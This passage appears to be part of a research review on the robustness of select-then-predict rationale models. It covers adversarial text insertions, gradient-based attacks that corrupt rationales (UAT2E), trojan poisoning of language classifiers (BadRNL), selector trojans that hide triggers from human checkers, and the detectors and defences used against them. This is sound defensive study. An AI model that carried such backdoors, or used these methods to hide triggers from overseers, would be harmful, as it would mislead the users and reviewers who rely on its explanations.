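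Selecting single words may have made this worse. If the rationale contains "dirty" but not "car", the predictor lacks the context that shows "dirty" is irrelevant. The full-text model receives both words, and it kept 79.3% accuracy while VIB fell to 59.3%. Leaving out context therefore protects the predictor from some misleading words but makes others harder to identify as irrelevant.

The rationale is faithful because the predictor did receive "dirty" and respond to it. It is also plausible, since a user who sees that word highlighted in a hotel review will probably accept the negative label. The user would have to read the surrounding words to see that the complaint is about a car.

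Chen and colleagues measure the attack capture rate, the share of the added text that enters the rationale. For models that select words, a low rate can mean that the selector took exactly the word the attacker wanted. The rate for VIB on hotel reviews was 18.4%, but a selector that keeps only "dirty" from "My car is dirty." has a rate of 20%, because the sentence has five tokens if the full stop counts.

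#### Human-marked rationales and a simple defence

On all three tasks that had human-marked rationales, VIB lost more accuracy under attack when trained with them than without them. The two versions scored about the same under attack, so training with human rationales gave an advantage only on ordinary text. On MultiRC, it raised gold-rationale F1 before the attack from 15.8 to 36.1, but it also raised the rate at which the selector included the added sentence from 35.8% to 58.7%. Human annotators had marked relevant-looking sentences in texts that contained no decoys, so the selector had no examples of relevant-looking sentences that it should leave out.

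Chen and colleagues then trained the selector to ignore added text by inserting two random Wikipedia sentences into each training text and penalising the selector for keeping them. On fact-checking, this cut the share of cases in which VIB kept the misleading sentence from 56.3% to 9.2%, and from 88.2% to 29.6% for the version trained with human rationales. Accuracy under attack rose from 82.6% to 87.0% and from 81.4% to 86.1%, respectively. The gains on MultiRC were about two points. It is encouraging that training on sentences unrelated to the text's topic helped against sentences written to look relevant. The team did not report this defence for hotel reviews, where the selector had trouble with single words.

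These attacks were also fairly weak, because the attacker writes a sentence from a template without knowing anything about the model. Chen and colleagues chose them to compare different models fairly, and expected that an attacker who used a model's gradients would probably break all the models.

### Changing the rationale but not the label

Zhang, Kong and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Attack for Explanation Robustness of Rationalization Models*, did give the attacker the gradients, but for a different purpose. Their attack, UAT2E, is designed to ruin the rationale without changing the label, so that users lose trust in a model that still gives the right answers.

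The attacker has full access to a trained model and looks for 25 tokens that work on every text in a dataset. They go into the text in five groups of five, four of them near the beginning and one at the end. In the targeted version, the selector should keep only the inserted tokens. In the untargeted version, it should drop the words it kept before, and the attacker does not care what replaces them. For the targeted version, the search minimises

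(difference between the actual mask and the desired mask) + 0.9 × (difference between the new and old predictions)

Mean squared error measures the difference between masks, and cross-entropy measures the difference between predictions. The desired mask is 1 for every inserted token and 0 for every original token. The untargeted version compares the new and old masks only on the original text, and reverses the sign of the first term so that the search pushes the two masks apart.

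The search works as follows:

1. It puts the same starting token in all 25 places.
2. It computes how a small change in each inserted token's numerical representation would change the total.
3. It moves each representation in the direction that lowers the total and finds the 15 nearest tokens in the vocabulary.
4. It tries these tokens one by one and keeps a replacement if it lowers the total.
5. It repeats the process for up to 100 rounds, or stops early if the tokens no longer change.

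The results are strings such as "yet coincidentally first as given". They are triggers in that they change the model's output, but nobody has planted anything in the model. An attacker who can tamper with training, as in the work by Kong and colleagues, has other options.

Zhang and colleagues ran 200 tests, covering five models, five datasets, two kinds of encoder, training with and without human rationales, and both versions of the attack. Besides VIB and SPECTRA, the models were RNP, which is the 2016 design; FR, whose selector and predictor share an encoder; and DR, which trains the two parts at different speeds. All of them proved vulnerable. Most of the results are in charts, but exact figures are available for SPECTRA on beer reviews, where Zhang and colleagues also tried the hand-written sentences from Chen and colleagues:

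| | UAT2E | Hand-written sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 91.67 → 91.13 | 91.07 → 76.92 |
| Overlap with human-marked rationale | 38.56 → 26.94 | 38.30 → 37.04 |
| Inserted tokens that entered the rationale | 51.13% | 14.91% |
| Original rationale tokens still selected | 58.48% | 83.29% |
| The same, counting only tokens that humans had also marked | 83.08% | 90.74% |

The hand-written sentence changed many labels but hardly changed the overlap with human rationales. UAT2E barely changed accuracy, but the average rationale included about 13 of its 25 tokens. Annotators marked about 26 tokens in a typical beer review, so a reader would easily notice 13 nonsense tokens.

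Zhang and colleagues report that the hand-written sentence lowered overlap by 3.95 points, but the scores they give differ by only 1.26. Their version of SPECTRA lost about 14 points of accuracy when this sentence was added, compared with 5.7 in the original experiments, so the two teams' versions are not equally robust. The rationale measures cover only texts whose label stayed the same.

#### An F1 score that may not be one

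Zhang and colleagues call their measure of overlap gold-rationale F1, but the formula they print is a different one. If m is the model's selection and g is the human-marked text, they divide the number of tokens in both by the number in either:

|m ∩ g| / |m ∪ g|

This is intersection over union. F1 is 2|m ∩ g| / (|m| + |g|). If m and g each have 10 tokens and share 5, F1 is 10/20 = 0.50 and intersection over union is 5/15 = 0.33.

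The scores of 38.56 and 26.94 are called F1, but the printed formula is for intersection over union. For a single text, an intersection over union of J corresponds to an F1 of 2J/(1 + J). If the program used the printed formula, applying this conversion to the averages gives rough F1 scores of about 55.7 and 42.4, a fall of 13.2 points. If the program computed F1 and the printed formula is a mistake, the fall is 11.6 points. The conclusion is the same either way, but comparing these scores with F1 scores from other papers requires knowing which measure the program used. The measures of how far the rationale shifted are also called F1, although their formulas give the share of old tokens that the selector kept.

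#### Nonsense can be a faithful rationale

Suppose the attack changes the rationale for the ruby beer from *lovely ruby red* to *however time lovely ruby*. The new rationale looks absurd, as a lone full stop would, but it can still be faithful because it is what the predictor received. UAT2E therefore shows that small additions to the input can redirect the selector and make the rationale less plausible, but not that the predictor receives anything other than the displayed words.

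The label may have stayed the same for either of two reasons. The predictor may still be relying on "lovely" and ignoring the nonsense. The SPECTRA test fits this explanation, since most of the tokens that both the model and humans had selected were still selected after the attack. Or the predictor may treat "however" or "time" as evidence for a positive label because of an accidental pattern in its training. The search could well find such patterns, because it favours tokens that preserve the prediction. Deleting the inserted tokens from the rationale and rerunning the predictor would help distinguish these explanations, but Zhang and colleagues do not report such a test.

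They trace the weakness to problems that exist before any attack. In 57.0% of the affected beer reviews, RNP's selection shifted towards punctuation and other meaningless tokens. For FR on hotel reviews, the figure was 66.6%. In other cases, the selector moved to real text about the wrong subject. In 48.1% of affected beer reviews, DR chose passages about something other than the beer's appearance. The attack is easier when the predictor can classify a review from full stops, because the attacker can then push the selector towards them without changing the predicted label.

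#### Better encoders and human rationales did not help

Zhang and colleagues compared BERT with a GRU, an older, recurrent network. They also compared models trained with and without human-marked rationales. Neither BERT nor human rationales made the explanations robust. Under attack, models trained with human rationales selected more nonsense and dropped words that annotators had marked. BERT models generally lost more points of overlap than GRU models, but a smaller proportion, because they had started with higher overlap. Whether BERT is more fragile therefore depends partly on which measure is used. Zhang and colleagues suggest that both BERT and human rationales give the attacker more accurate gradients.

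An attacker without access to the model can also disturb its rationales. Tokens found on one BERT model still affected the rationales of others, though less strongly, and fewer of the tokens entered the rationales. For film reviews and MultiRC, insertions near the end of a text had more effect, probably because the human-marked evidence in those datasets tends to be there. Chen and colleagues had found that FEVER and SQuAD were most vulnerable at the beginning, so it isn't safe to ignore any position.

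### Training against attacks

The usual defence against attacks is adversarial training, which means training the model on altered inputs. Li, Hu and colleagues (2022) used it in a model called AT-BMC and report that it cut the success rate of attacks by up to 69% (*Unifying Model Explainability and Robustness for Joint Text Classification and Rationale Extraction*).

AT-BMC's classifier reads the full text and outputs a label. An extractor trained on human-marked rationales then marks a rationale, using the same encoder and the predicted label. Because the model predicts before it selects, the structural guarantee does not apply, and the result is not direct evidence of whether a selector can shield a predictor.

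The training uses two kinds of alteration. The program replaces names, places and numbers outside the human-marked rationale, on the assumption that this leaves the correct label unchanged. It also makes small changes δ to the numerical representation of the words and trains the network on the worst ones it can find:

minimise over θ the largest value of loss(f(x + δ), y) for any δ no larger than ε

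Here θ stands for the network's parameters, f is the classifier, and ε limits the size of the change.

Li and colleagues tested the model on 100 film reviews with three programs that replace words until the label changes. The baseline was an ordinary BERT classifier. In this test, the success rate is the share of attacked reviews whose label the program changed.

| Attack | Success against BERT | Success against AT-BMC | BERT's accuracy under attack | AT-BMC's accuracy under attack |
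|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 98.9% | 57.7% | 1% | 22% |
| TextBugger | 90.0% | 26.9% | 9% | 38% |
| PWWS | 96.7% | 26.9% | 3% | 38% |

The 69% is the difference of 69.75 percentage points between the attack success rates for PWWS. These rates are hard to compare. If 38 of 100 reviews still had the correct label after an attack that succeeded 26.92% of the time, the attack must have started from only 52 correctly labelled reviews, since 14 of 52 is 26.92%. The same calculation gives 90 for the baseline. Li and colleagues do not explain the difference, and 52 is oddly low for a model with 94% accuracy on the full test set. Accuracy under attack is the safer comparison. It rises from 3% to 38%, which is a large improvement, but the model still mislabels most of the attacked reviews.

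AT-BMC was harder to attack than the baseline. PWWS replaced 17.4% of the words on average, compared with 5.9% for the baseline. But Li and colleagues attacked only the labels and did not measure what happened to the rationales. Their evidence that robust models give better rationales comes from ordinary text. Removing both kinds of adversarial training lowered the overlap with human rationales, which measures plausibility rather than faithfulness, from 50.6 to 47.7 on film reviews and from 57.3 to 54.7 on MultiRC.

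Zhang and colleagues ran part of the missing test by training RNP on Li and colleagues' altered film reviews and MultiRC texts, then attacking its rationales with UAT2E. The training did not make the rationales noticeably more robust, and the GRU version became more vulnerable on film reviews. This doesn't show how well AT-BMC's rationales would withstand the attack, because RNP is a different model and received only the word replacements. Training on changed names and numbers also prepares a model poorly for inserted nonsense. Chen and colleagues trained the selector to leave out inserted text, which is closer to the weakness UAT2E exploits, but neither team tested this defence against UAT2E.

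Models for data other than text can also make robust predictions without giving robust explanations. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) notes that adversarial training often gives image classifiers features that people find easier to interpret, but that this benefit does not extend to some other kinds of data, where the training can make explanations less faithful.

### Changing the label but not the explanation

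The reverse of UAT2E would be more dangerous, because a user would see a familiar explanation beside a wrong label. *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Explanation for Time Series Classifiers via Dual-Target Attacks* (2026) demonstrates such an attack, TSEF, on programs that classify series of measurements, such as heart recordings. TSEF forces the classifier to output a label the attacker chooses while keeping the explanation close to the one for the original class. It did both on all the datasets tested, which undermines the common assumption that a stable, sensible explanation is a sign of a trustworthy decision.

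The structural guarantee gives a select-then-predict text model some protection against this if the program cuts the text before encoding it, because an attacker can then change the label only by changing what the predictor receives. In a text, that usually means changing the displayed words, unless the predictor responds to their positions or to the length of the text. In a heart recording, the attacker can slightly alter the values inside the highlighted stretch, and the highlight still covers the same part.

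The protection is useful only if someone can spot the change. A user normally sees the altered text but not the original rationale. If the rationale for a hotel review is "dirty", the user has to read the surrounding sentence to discover that the word describes a car. The highlight at least leads the user to that sentence, which an ordinary classifier's label would not do.

Added text can change which words the selector picks, for example from *lovely ruby red* to *smell is faint*, without appearing in the rationale itself. The rationale would then not point to the added text, because every highlighted word would come from the genuine review and the phrase that caused the change would be in the unmarked text.

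## Can a trojan planted in training get past the selector?

An attacker who controls a model's training can teach both the selector and the predictor to respond to a trigger, which an attacker who only adds text to the input cannot do. Kong and colleagues tested whether a select-then-predict model makes such an attack harder. They assumed an attacker who knows everything about the model, can alter the training data and controls the training, like a developer who publishes a finished model on a site such as Hugging Face.

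### Why ordinary poisoning does poorly

To poison an ordinary classifier, an attacker inserts the trigger into some training texts and gives them the chosen label. The classifier reads every word, so it can learn to associate the trigger with that label. In a select-then-predict model, the predictor can learn this association only from texts where the selector keeps the trigger.

Suppose a poisoned copy of the ruby beer review contains a trigger word T and has the label "negative". If the selector keeps *lovely ruby red T*, the predictor can learn that T means "negative". If the selector drops T, the predictor receives *lovely ruby red* with the label "negative". It learns nothing about T from this mislabelled example and gets slightly worse at recognising praise. Keeping T also doesn't reduce the training loss until the predictor responds to T, so the interlocking problem arises again and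 hinders the attacker.

The table shows results for recurrent (GRU) networks on the fact-checking dataset FEVER, with words as triggers. BadNet is a standard poisoning method from work on images, and Cbat is a 2024 method for language models. BadRNL is the attack that Kong and colleagues designed for models with rationales. The first two columns of figures are for text without a trigger.

| Model | Accuracy | Gold-rationale F1 | Attack success rate |
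|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched | 69.33% | 42.33 | 7.57% |
| BadNet | 65.61% | 33.76 | 47.07% |
| Cbat | 65.33% | 36.12 | 61.23% |
| BadRNL | 68.76% | 42.17 | 100.00% |

BadNet got the chosen label only 47.07% of the time and also damaged the model's ordinary performance. Both results would be expected if the selector often dropped the trigger and left the predictor with mislabelled examples. If dropped triggers were the only obstacle, the predictor would have received the trigger in about 43% of the texts, since success in all of those and in 7.57% of the rest gives 47.07%.

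Kong and colleagues likewise conclude that the selector filters out unsuitable triggers. But in the main text they don't report how often the selector kept the trigger, although Zhang and colleagues had already measured this in their attack on finished models. They also don't compare the result with that of a full-text classifier poisoned in the same way, so BadNet's low score could partly reflect weak triggers or a small network.

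### What the tailored attack changes

BadRNL also trains the selector to treat the trigger as evidence. Its training data include human-marked rationales, and in the poisoned texts the trigger counts as part of the rationale. The selector therefore learns to keep the trigger directly from these rationales, rather than indirectly from the predictor's errors. In the training objective that Kong and colleagues publish, the predictor also learns from the marked rationales instead of the selector's choices, so it receives the trigger in every poisoned text, even before the selector has learned to keep it.

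The attack also uses triggers chosen for each dataset and controls the order in which the model learns from clean and poisoned texts. Kong and colleagues argue that the poisoned texts are easier to learn because the model needs only one fixed association to label them, whereas judging genuine claims takes many different clues.

BadRNL had a success rate of 100.00% on both FEVER and MultiRC, whether the triggers were words or whole sentences. On FEVER, poisoning 5% of the training data was enough for a strong attack. Poisoning more than a certain share of the data lowered accuracy and overlap with human rationales, so an attacker who wants to stay unnoticed has a reason to poison sparingly.

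#### Which ingredient does the work?

One experiment tested BadRNL with randomly chosen triggers instead of its special ones. Its success rate on FEVER was 67.38% for word triggers and 89.12% for sentence triggers, compared with 47.07% and 51.39% for BadNet. The special triggers therefore account for part of BadRNL's advantage, especially for words, but the training seems to matter too.

It is harder to tell how much comes from teaching the selector. The ordinary poisoning objective uses only labels, while BadRNL's also uses human-marked rationales. The main text does not state whether the BadNet and Cbat models were trained with those rationales. If they were not, BadRNL had both extra information and a different attack, and the comparison cannot separate their effects. The same problem affects the comparison with the untouched model. With sentence triggers on FEVER, BadRNL scored slightly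 higher than the untouched model on both accuracy (70.31% against 69.65%) and gold-rationale F1 (43.06 against 42.33). Training on human-marked rationales could plausibly explain these gains.

Kong and colleagues removed the loss that trains the selector on marked rationales, but the published comparison shows the effect on gold-rationale F1, not on attack success. On FEVER, F1 fell from 42.48 to 41.95 for word triggers and from 43.06 to 41.81 for sentence triggers. Both lower scores are still well above BadNet's 33.76 and 35.19, so missing human rationales cannot be the whole reason for BadNet's poor overlap. Its triggers or training schedule may also have contributed. A clearer test would give every model the same human-marked rationales and triggers and vary only whether the trigger counts as evidence.

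#### Where the trigger stands

The attack works best when the trigger comes just before the first piece of human-marked evidence. These are the success rates on FEVER:

| Position of the trigger | Words | Sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the text | 87.73% | 90.43% |
| Before the first marked evidence | 100.00% | 100.00% |
| End of the text | 88.61% | 47.98% |

Kong and colleagues suggest that the penalty for scattered selections helps the attacker. With the illustrative weights used earlier (0.1 per token and 0.05 per break), selecting a trigger word next to a phrase that the selector already keeps adds 0.1 to the penalty. Selecting the same word elsewhere adds 0.2, because it creates two more breaks. A rule meant to make rationales readable therefore penalizes a trigger less when it is beside real evidence.

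Accuracy on clean text also differs slightly between the three positions, which suggests that each row comes from a separately trained model. In that case, the 47.98% shows that a trojan is harder to plant when its trigger is at the end of a text, not what happens when someone moves a finished trojan's trigger there. Even the weakest position would be useful to an attacker who can submit the same claim several times in different wordings.

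### Four defences

Kong and colleagues then tried four defences:

- **Adversarial training** trains the model on examples made with the attacker's own triggers.
- **ONION** uses a language model, GPT-2, to find and remove words that look out of place.
- **Z-score** reduces the model's reliance on words with a suspiciously strong statistical link to one label.
- **AttDef** uses scores of each word's influence on the output to find inserted text.

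The table shows BadRNL's success rate under each:

| Task and trigger | No defence | Adversarial training | ONION | Z-score | AttDef |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER, words | 100.00% | 83.22% | 96.67% | 99.93% | 84.29% |
| FEVER, sentences | 100.00% | 89.10% | 93.21% | 92.91% | 90.16% |
| MultiRC, words | 100.00% | 100.00% | 99.70% | 93.23% | 91.28% |
| MultiRC, sentences | 100.00% | 98.25% | 95.38% | 96.78% | 94.37% |

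No defence brought the success rate below 83%. The result for adversarial training is the most surprising, because the training examples contained the triggers, which a real defender would not know. Such training ought to weaken the association considerably, so the result depends heavily on how thorough the training was.

The ONION figure for words on FEVER deserves less weight than the others. In the same test, ONION appeared to help BadNet, whose success rate rose from 47.07% to 76.67%. The success rates under ONION, 76.67% and 96.67%, equal 23/30 and 29/30, and the matching accuracies, 65.00% and 62.50%, equal 26/40 and 25/40. Such round fractions suggest a test on a few dozen texts rather than the full FEVER test set of 6,075. The other results still support the same conclusion without this figure.

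Two of the defences, adversarial training and Z-score, also don't fit the scenario of a malicious publisher. They act on the training, which the attacker controls, and someone who downloads a finished model normally has neither the poisoned data nor the triggers. ONION and AttDef can examine texts as they arrive. In *can we find whether models have been backdoored*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues complain more broadly that research on data poisoning doesn't match the threats that matter in practice.

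### How much of the success comes from the trojan?

On MultiRC, models without a trojan already gave the attacker's label to 64.19% of texts with word triggers and 75.04% of texts with sentence triggers. BadRNL therefore added at most 36 and 25 percentage points, compared with 92 and 73 points on FEVER.

Kong and colleagues suggest that MultiRC may have inherent weaknesses, but their method of choosing triggers offers a more specific explanation. They search for text that makes a clean model give the wrong label, so the triggers already work as attacks on a finished model. The ONION results support this. Filtering the texts cut the clean models' figures to 27.60% and 18.29%, which suggests that the inserted text had caused most of the wrong labels. These models' labels are also easy to change, since their accuracy on MultiRC was below 60%, barely better than always giving the more common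 answer.

The figures also depend on which texts count. Liu and Zou (2026), in *When Explanations Betray Backdoors*, define the attack success rate as

(1/N) Σ 1[f(x) = target label]

where the sum runs over N texts containing the trigger, and 1[…] is one if the statement in brackets is true and zero otherwise. If the N texts include some whose correct label is already the target, a perfectly honest model will "succeed" on them. Leaving those out still counts ordinary mistakes as successes. The untouched FEVER model was wrong on about 31% of claims, so if its mistakes were evenly spread over the two labels, it would give the target label to about 31% of the other claims without any trigger.

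The reported 7.57% is much lower. Either the model's mistakes were mostly in the other direction, or the test counted only texts that the model had labelled correctly before the attacker added the trigger. Kong and colleagues define the rate as the probability that the model puts a text with the trigger in the target class, which fits both explanations. This uncertainty hardly affects the conclusion on FEVER, where the rate rose from 7.57% to 100%. It matters more on MultiRC, where the starting rate was so high.

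### A good rationale on clean text is no reassurance

Because BadRNL's gold-rationale F1 is about as high as the untouched model's, Kong and colleagues write that its rationales "remain faithful to the input, even under backdoor conditions". The scores cannot support this, because gold-rationale F1 measures plausibility rather than faithfulness, and these scores come from text without a trigger. They show that the trojan is well hidden during ordinary testing.

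Measuring the overlap on texts with the trigger would not help much either. According to Zhang and colleagues, an average FEVER text has about 286 tokens, and annotators marked 22.1% of them, or about 63. If a poisoned model selected all 63 and a three-token trigger, its F1 would be 2 × 63 / (63 + 66), or 0.98. The trigger would reverse the label but lower the score by only 0.02. Zhang and colleagues warn that this measure may not accurately reflect changes in a rationale.

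The rationales may well be faithful by the field's usual definition, because the structural guarantee holds with or without a trojan.

### Would a reader notice?

The structural guarantee gives some protection against BadRNL. A trojan in the predictor can respond to a trigger word only if the predictor receives that word, and in a model that cuts the text first, the rationale shows the user every word the predictor receives. The attacker can't train the model to hide a trigger that the predictor relies on, because the guarantee comes from the program that blanks the unselected words, not from the trained weights. It therefore holds if the user runs the downloaded weights with trustworthy code. If the attacker also supplies the code, the user has to check that it cuts the text first.

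A careful reader of a poisoned beer review would notice that the praise in the rationale, *lovely ruby red T*, contradicts the label "negative", and that T looks out of place. Deleting T from the rationale and rerunning the predictor should change the label back to "positive", which would identify T as the cause. An ordinary classifier would not give the reader such a short list of words to check.

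This protection fails if nobody reads the rationales, as on a site that sorts thousands of reviews automatically. It is also weaker if the reader does not know the right answer or if the trigger does not stand out. In a film review that Kong and colleagues use as an example, the trigger is a common English word that could pass for a typo. A reader checking a 66-token rationale on an unfamiliar subject might well ignore it.

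Triggers don't have to be single words or nonsense. *The Ultimate Cookbook for Invisible Poison* (You and Lowd, 2025) uses fine-grained attributes of writing style as triggers for text classifiers. Human readers in its tests often noticed fewer of these triggers than those used in earlier attacks, even though the new attack was often more effective. The paper does not attack select-then-predict models. But if a predictor learned to respond to a style, the highlighted words could carry that style without any one word looking suspicious. Deleting one word at a time would then reveal little, and the selector could not easily filter out the trigger, because any phrase it kept might contain it.

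### A trojan in the selector

An attacker could also plant the trojan in the selector and leave the predictor unchanged. A trigger T at the end of the ruby beer review would then make the selector keep *smell is faint* instead of *lovely ruby red*, and the predictor would respond normally to the complaint. T would stay in the unmarked text, as hostile text does when the selector leaves it out.

| | Trojan in the predictor | Trojan in the selector |
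|---|---|---|
| What the trigger changes | The label for the selected words | The choice of words |
| Is the trigger in the rationale? | Yes, if the program cuts first | Not necessarily |
| What the user sees | The trigger, often beside evidence for another label | Genuine text that fits the label |
| How to expose it | Delete the trigger from the rationale and rerun the predictor | Delete the trigger from the full text and rerun the whole model |
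| What limits the attack | The selector has to keep the trigger | The text has to contain something that leads the predictor to the target label |

This possibility follows from the architecture. The structural guarantee holds only while the mask stays fixed, and this trojan works by changing the mask.

Zheng and colleagues' disguised model, whose selector hides a classifier that reads the full text, shows how such a trojan could work. If that classifier contains an ordinary trojan, the model gives a review with the trigger the attacker's label and selects three words from the review that support the label, which need not include the trigger.

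A selector with a trojan is a dominant selector that hides evidence an attacker has chosen. In Jacovi and Goldberg's example, training the selector to imitate human rationales rewards it indirectly for hiding evidence. An attacker who controls the training can directly reward the selector for leaving the trigger out of the rationale.

The attack cannot succeed on every text. A review with nothing but praise may contain no words that the predictor would label "negative", and if only 70% of reviews contain such words, the success rate cannot exceed 70%. But such words may be common, since the second selector that Liu and colleagues trained often found text that a standard predictor labelled wrongly. An attacker who also trains the predictor could remove this limit by teaching it a code in which, for example, the position of the selected words signals the label.

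No one seems to have published a demonstration of a selector trojan in a text model. BadRNL doesn't qualify because it trains the selector to display the trigger. It is therefore unknown how high a success rate such a trojan could reach or how much it would harm performance on ordinary text.

### Hidden triggers in other self-explaining models

The nearest demonstration comes from images. Baniecki and Biecek (2025), in *Birds look like cars*, attacked prototype networks, which classify a picture by comparing its parts with stored examples and show the user which parts matched. One of their targets, PIP-Net, classified skin lesions as benign or malignant with 85% accuracy. They compare three kinds of backdoor:

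- With a simple backdoor, one of the prototypes highlights the trigger, so a person inspecting the explanation could find it.
- With a disguised backdoor, the trigger changes the label, but the model shows the explanation it would have given without the trigger.
- With a "red herring", the explanation changes too, and seems to give a natural reason for the new label.

The simple backdoor resembles BadRNL, and the red herring resembles a trojan in the selector. But a full PIP-Net-style disguise would not carry over to a text model that cuts its input before encoding it. Prototype networks match parts of an image in an internal encoding, which the attacker can train, whereas the predictor in such a text model has no access to the text that was cut. A text model that encodes first, such as the human rights model described earlier, is more exposed, because a trigger in a dropped paragraph could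 still affect the encodings of the selected ones.

*Backdooring Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) had already described red herrings and full disguises for methods that explain a model's predictions. In *Backdoor Attacks on the DNN Interpretation System*, Fang and Choromanska (2022) used a backdoor to alter image classifiers' saliency maps, which highlight important pixels, with little effect on the predictions. Concept bottleneck models, another self-explaining design, first describe an input in named concepts and then classify that description. Baniecki and Biecek discuss them as a defence against the attacks on prototypes, but *CAT* (2024) presents backdoors for these models too.

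### Looking for the trigger from outside

A user who suspects a hidden trigger can delete the words outside the rationale one at a time, rerunning the whole model after each deletion. If a 145-word review has a 19-word rationale, finding a one-word trigger takes at most 126 runs. A changed rationale would be weak evidence of a trojan, because Zheng and colleagues found that harmless word swaps often change it too. A changed label would be stronger evidence, although an unstable selector might also change the label in a model without a trojan. The method is too slow for checking every text, and it would miss a trigger made of several words if any one of them were enough to activate the trojan.

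Liu and Zou looked for faster checks that need only a model's answers. They studied language models that return a label with a short written reason or quotations from the text. The person checking has 256 clean examples but no knowledge of the trigger. Their simplest score, Groundedness Drift, measures how far the written reason departs from the input:

drift = 1 − the larger of two values: the share of the reason's content words that occur in the input, and the reason's similarity to the closest clause

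The check flags a reason if its drift is unusually high compared with clean texts that have the same predicted label. It relies on a common weakness in ordinary backdoors, where the attacker changes the label but does not train the model to give a suitable explanation. *When Backdoors Speak* (2024) also reports that backdoors make language models' explanations worse. Across two models, five datasets and four kinds of attack, Groundedness Drift missed fewer attacks than every other detector tested, with thresholds intended to flag 5% of clean texts.

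This score would be useless for a select-then-predict model, because every word of an extracted rationale occurs in the input. The share is therefore always 1 and the drift always zero, even if the rationale is only the trigger.

The more elaborate check by Liu and Zou is easier to adapt. It asks the model to label the quoted evidence alone, the text without that evidence, and up to five separate parts of the text. Part of its score is the share of these answers that look suspicious: a part or the evidence alone gets a different label from the whole, or the text keeps its label after the evidence is gone. Suppose an attacker adds a trigger to one of five parts of a business story, and the model labels the story "sport". The table shows what would happen if the trojan worked perfectly and the rest of the story were clearly about business:

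| | Parts with a different label | Evidence alone has a different label | Same label without the evidence | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No trojan | 0 of 5 | No | Yes | 1/7 = 0.14 |
| Trigger in the evidence | 4 of 5 | No | No | 4/7 = 0.57 |
| Trigger outside the evidence | 4 of 5 | No | Yes | 5/7 = 0.71 |

In the last row, the trigger remains after the evidence is gone, and the selector finds other words that the predictor labels "sport". Both trojans stand out because four parts of the story don't contain the trigger. But an ordinary film review that praises the acting in one part and condemns the plot in another would also score highly, so the threshold has to allow for such reviews. An attacker who knows about the check can also train against it. When Liu and Zou tested attackers who manipulated the explanation along with the label, the check recovered some of the signal but not all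 of it.

Restricting the selector could block hidden triggers without any search for them. In SUWR, everything the selector reads stays in the rationale, so a trigger outside the rationale could not affect the selection or the label. Like the guarantee for the predictor, this one comes from the program and would hold whatever weights an attacker had trained, provided the user runs trustworthy code. A trigger inside the rationale could still work, but the user would be able to see it. SUWR is still hard to use on text, however, because its selector has to start choosing words before it has read any.

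## Do the guarantees hold when language models select the evidence?

Developers no longer have to train a selector, because they can instruct a large language model to quote the relevant passages of a document and then use them to answer a question. The output looks like a rationale and a label, but whether the guarantee about unselected text holds depends on what text the model receives when it writes the answer.

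### One review, two programs

Suppose two programs ask a language model whether the ruby beer's reviewer liked its appearance. Both programs show the quote *lovely ruby red* and the answer "yes".

The first program calls the model twice. The first call supplies the question q and the review d, and the model returns quotes h. Ordinary code checks that every quote occurs in the review. The second call supplies only the question and the quotes, so the answer comes from p(q, h). If someone changes "faint" to "foul" in the review and the quotes stay the same, the second call's input also stays the same, and the structural guarantee carries over. However, language models usually choose their words partly at random, so repeating the same input leaves the probability of each answer unchanged but may produce a different answer.

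The second program calls the model once, and the model writes the quote and then the answer with the whole review still in its input. The answer comes from p(q, d, h), so changing "faint" to "foul" could turn it into "no" even if the quote stayed the same. A user who sees only the quote and the answer cannot tell which program produced them.

In the first program, the guarantee depends on the code that checks the quotes. Without that check, the first call could invent a sentence, such as "the reviewer loved the look", and pass on a verdict instead of evidence. *ACL-Verbatim* (2026), a system for research questions, instructs its model to copy exact passages and to return an empty list when a document contains nothing relevant, but these instructions don't guarantee that the model will comply.

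Even when the quotes are exact, the first call can, like any other selector, choose an answer and then quote the words that fit it. The order of the quotes can also carry information. *ACL-Verbatim* asks for the most relevant passages first, and five passages have 120 possible orders, enough to encode 6.9 bits. Such a code is less likely here than in a jointly trained model, because the two calls haven't been trained to share one.

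### Highlights that stay inside the document

*Attribute First, then Generate* (Slobodkin, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that summarises documents and answers questions about them. A language model first copies relevant passages, and the program drops any it cannot find in the documents. The model then sorts the remaining passages into groups, one for each sentence of the summary or answer, and writes the sentences one at a time.

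In the published formula, each new sentence depends only on its group of passages and the sentences before it. But the later steps also receive the documents, with markers around the selected passages. In the version that prompts Google's Gemini model, the program removes only the text after the last marked passage in each document, so the guarantee covers only that removed text.

The results are consistent with a leak. Human annotators found that the cited passages fully supported 79.9% of summary sentences, compared with 89.3% for ALCE, a method that cites whole documents. Of the 109 sentences without full support, about 42% had partial support, and the missing details were often in the same sentence as the highlight or the one next to it, so the model had probably used text outside the highlights.

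The citations are still useful for checking facts. In question answering, 94.4% of sentences had full support, compared with 87.6% for ALCE. The citations averaged 48 tokens instead of 2,153, and annotators needed 35 seconds instead of 59 to check an answer. Passing on only the highlights would close the leak, but a passage that begins with "he" or "this treatment" may be unclear on its own, as "dirty" was without "car".

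### Quotes and answer in one pass

Elbakian and Carton (2025), in *Retrieving Versus Understanding Extractive Evidence in Few-Shot Learning*, tested GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 on 300 texts from each of five datasets with human-marked evidence. They had the models write quotes and a label together, and accept that such explanations are "intrinsically unfaithful" because the model merely writes them alongside the label. Asking for the quotes first does not change this.

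The quotes were not always real either. GPT-4 failed to return even one valid quote in 40.33% of cases on full scientific articles, compared with 2% or less on the three datasets with shorter texts.

Elbakian and Carton asked whether bad quotes signal a wrong label. On scientific claims, GPT-4's quotes had an average F1 of 0.76 against the human-marked evidence when the label was right and 0.11 when it was wrong. Much of this gap may come from the scoring. When a text neither supports nor contradicts a claim, it has no marked evidence, so any quote given for a wrong label has zero precision. Consistent with this, recall was almost the same for right and wrong labels (0.77 and 0.75), while precision fell from 0.84 to 0.12. On MultiRC, where every question has marked evidence, F1 fell only from 0.71 to 0.59.

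They also varied what the model received. The table shows GPT-4's accuracy:

| Task | Whole text, quotes before label | Human-marked evidence alone | Text without that evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a passage (MultiRC) | 86.1% | 82.7% | 66.3% |
| Scientific claims (SciFact) | 83.3% | 90.7% | 63.3% |
| Personal attacks (WikiAttack) | 74.3% | 91.7% | 53.3% |
| Medical trials (Evidence Inference) | 88.8% | 92.0% | 72.1% |
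| Health claims (HealthFC) | 78.3% | 85.0% | 67.7% |

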